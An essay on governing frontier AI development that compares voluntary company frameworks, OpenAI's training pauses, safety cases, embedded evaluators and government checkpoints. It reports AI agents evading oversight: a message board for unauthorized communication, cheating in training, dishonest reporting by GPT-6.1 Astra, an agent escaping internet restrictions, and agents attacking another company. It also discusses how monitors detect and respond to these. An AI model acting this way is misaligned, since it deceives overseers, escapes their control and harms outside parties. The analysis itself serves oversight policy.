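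The first finding depends partly on a strict definition. Coggins and colleagues count something as a demand only if nobody can get around it, and a company's voluntary policy will almost always fail that test. The chief executive's discretion is the more important finding, because it means the person who most wants to launch a product may also decide whether the safety evidence is good enough.

A voluntary rule can nevertheless change what a company does, even when compliance is expensive. OpenAI followed its framework when it slowed Astra, and its other pauses that summer went further than the framework required. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says that it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August.

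A company's own commitment can also disappear when compliance becomes too burdensome. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The familiar argument against unilateral restraint gives this change some support. But companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, which is when Anthropic's old pledge would have mattered most.

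David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's framework and has since left, thinks rules alone won't fix this. He wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and should run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It did so several times in 2026, though the longest pauses came after its agents attacked another company.

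### Checking before training continues

OpenAI now argues for earlier checks. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a high score. OpenAI would like the documents to become full safety cases but says nobody can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

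Under the guidelines, 卜淑情 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone other than the author of the safety case would write a dissent looking for flaws in it, and the training team would have to answer. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist would then review the case, and any of them could veto the run. Training would stop automatically if a high-priority alert went unanswered for too long. Auditors would have enough access to check the company's claims, and the company would store the agents' records in a form nobody could alter.

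These rules fit the July breach well. The message board first appeared during training, and OpenAI later found that cheating and unauthorized communication had become more common during a run that contributed to the research model. A dissenter who saw those trends in June would have had a strong argument for stopping. But everyone with a veto works for the company, and the chief executive can replace them.

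The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the September guidelines also don't cover how a company's staff or customers use a trained model. OpenAI partly filled that gap on 18 November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools and believes frontier training should happen without live internet access. Its safety advisers "may" review the decisions, which leaves some of the discretion that worried Coggins and colleagues.

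ARI wants the government to do the checking. Under its blueprint, "deployment" includes internal use, so a developer would have to meet federal safety standards even for a model it never sold. Government examiners would supervise the largest developers continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises big banks. Developers would also report confidentially each quarter on how far AI systems were automating their research. In an emergency, officials could halt development or internal use, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

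The four possible checkpoints reveal different things.

| Time of the check | What an examiner can inspect | Harm it is best placed to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The test environment, the company's security, the training plan and the record of earlier models | Escapes through weak barriers |
| During training | Partly trained versions, alerts and trends in behaviour | Bad habits that further training would strengthen |
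| Before internal use | The trained model and the limits on its access | Sabotage and misuse by employees |
| Before release | The customer version and its safeguards | Misuse by outsiders, and publication of weights that nobody can recall |

A release check is still necessary under any of these schemes. Even if staff test a model for months, some future customers may be more inventive or malicious than anyone who used it during testing. If the weights will be downloadable, the check is also the last chance to decide against releasing them.

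### The costs of checking earlier

Evidence about a model is weaker early on because the model is unfinished or does not exist yet. Suppose that 2 of every 100 planned training runs would produce a model that tries to escape, and that a review before training flags 60% of those runs and 20% of the others. It would flag about 21 runs, of which only about 1 would be dangerous. A second review of all 100 runs, halfway through training, that flagged 90% of the dangerous runs and 5% of the others would flag about 7, of which about 2 would be dangerous. These numbers are invented, but any early forecast of a rare problem will produce many false alarms.

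A regulator that forbade every training run that the first review flagged would therefore stop a lot of harmless research. If a flag instead leads to a stronger barrier and closer monitoring, false alarms do much less harm. An examiner can also test a barrier before training begins, without predicting how the model will behave. So the objection about weak evidence is strong against early bans but fairly weak against early containment rules.

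Earlier checks also cover much more activity. A company releases a few models in a year, while its researchers may start hundreds of training runs and experiments. Examiners could not review each of them for 60 days. They would do better to approve the facility and its procedures, then require a separate review only for runs that exceed a limit on computing power, capability or access. Officials oversee laboratories that handle dangerous germs in roughly this way, approving the building and the safety rules but not every experiment.

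Monitoring is expensive even without a regulator. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it monitors. If that activity costs $500 million a year, monitoring would cost another $100 million. A frontier developer can afford this, but a university group probably can't, which is a good reason to exempt small projects with weak models.

Delay at this stage also hurts a company more competitively, because a company that has to stop training can't use the wait to work on its next model. That is a reason to apply the same rules to all leading developers, and to let training continue under tighter controls where examiners have found no serious fault.

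Inspection inside a company also means giving outsiders access to valuable secrets. OpenAI agreed in November to let four organizations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, assess its models during training and internal use. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms for Apollo, which will have a team of six at the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

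Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised in September. The restriction on conversations is a weakness. The July breach involved warnings that only some employees knew about, and an inspector might first learn of such a problem from a worried engineer. But unrestricted access would make it easier for someone to leak trade secrets or steal model weights, so the inspectors would need security checks of their own. A government inspector could receive the engineer's warning in confidence and order the company to fix the problem without making it public.

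### Evidence about where checks do most good

A count of serious incidents by stage would help, but it could easily mislead. Incidents inside a company are easier to find, because companies watch their own agents closely and can't see everything that customers do with a model. A count also ignores how much harm each incident did. Most small incidents might happen during training, while a single customer caused most of the damage. Investigators should record the harm as well as the number of incidents, include near misses, and work out the earliest point at which a check could have stopped each one.

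They should also record how quickly people acted on a warning. On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI got past its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the run. In August, the company had said staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of one of the most severe alerts. If this alert was in that category, OpenAI detected the problem but responded too slowly, and a better test before release would have made no difference.

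Developers could measure how much each review adds. For the next ten frontier models, separate teams could record their verdicts before training, halfway through, before internal use and before release, without seeing the earlier verdicts. Suppose three of the ten turn out to have a serious fault. If the halfway review had found all three, the company should repair such faults at that stage, before its staff depend on the model. If it had found none, a regulator would have little reason to trust halfway reviews and should rely on containment until a later check. OpenAI could provide a first case by publishing when GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonest reporting first appeared in training and whether anyone noticed.

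Monitors need a similar trial. The July breach is too easy a test now that everyone knows what happened. An outside team could secretly stage new kinds of misbehaviour in working training runs, inside a contained network, and measure how many the monitor catches and how long staff take to stop them. If good results in such trials held up as models became more capable, regulators could reasonably shift some of their effort from the final weeks before a launch to oversight inside the companies.
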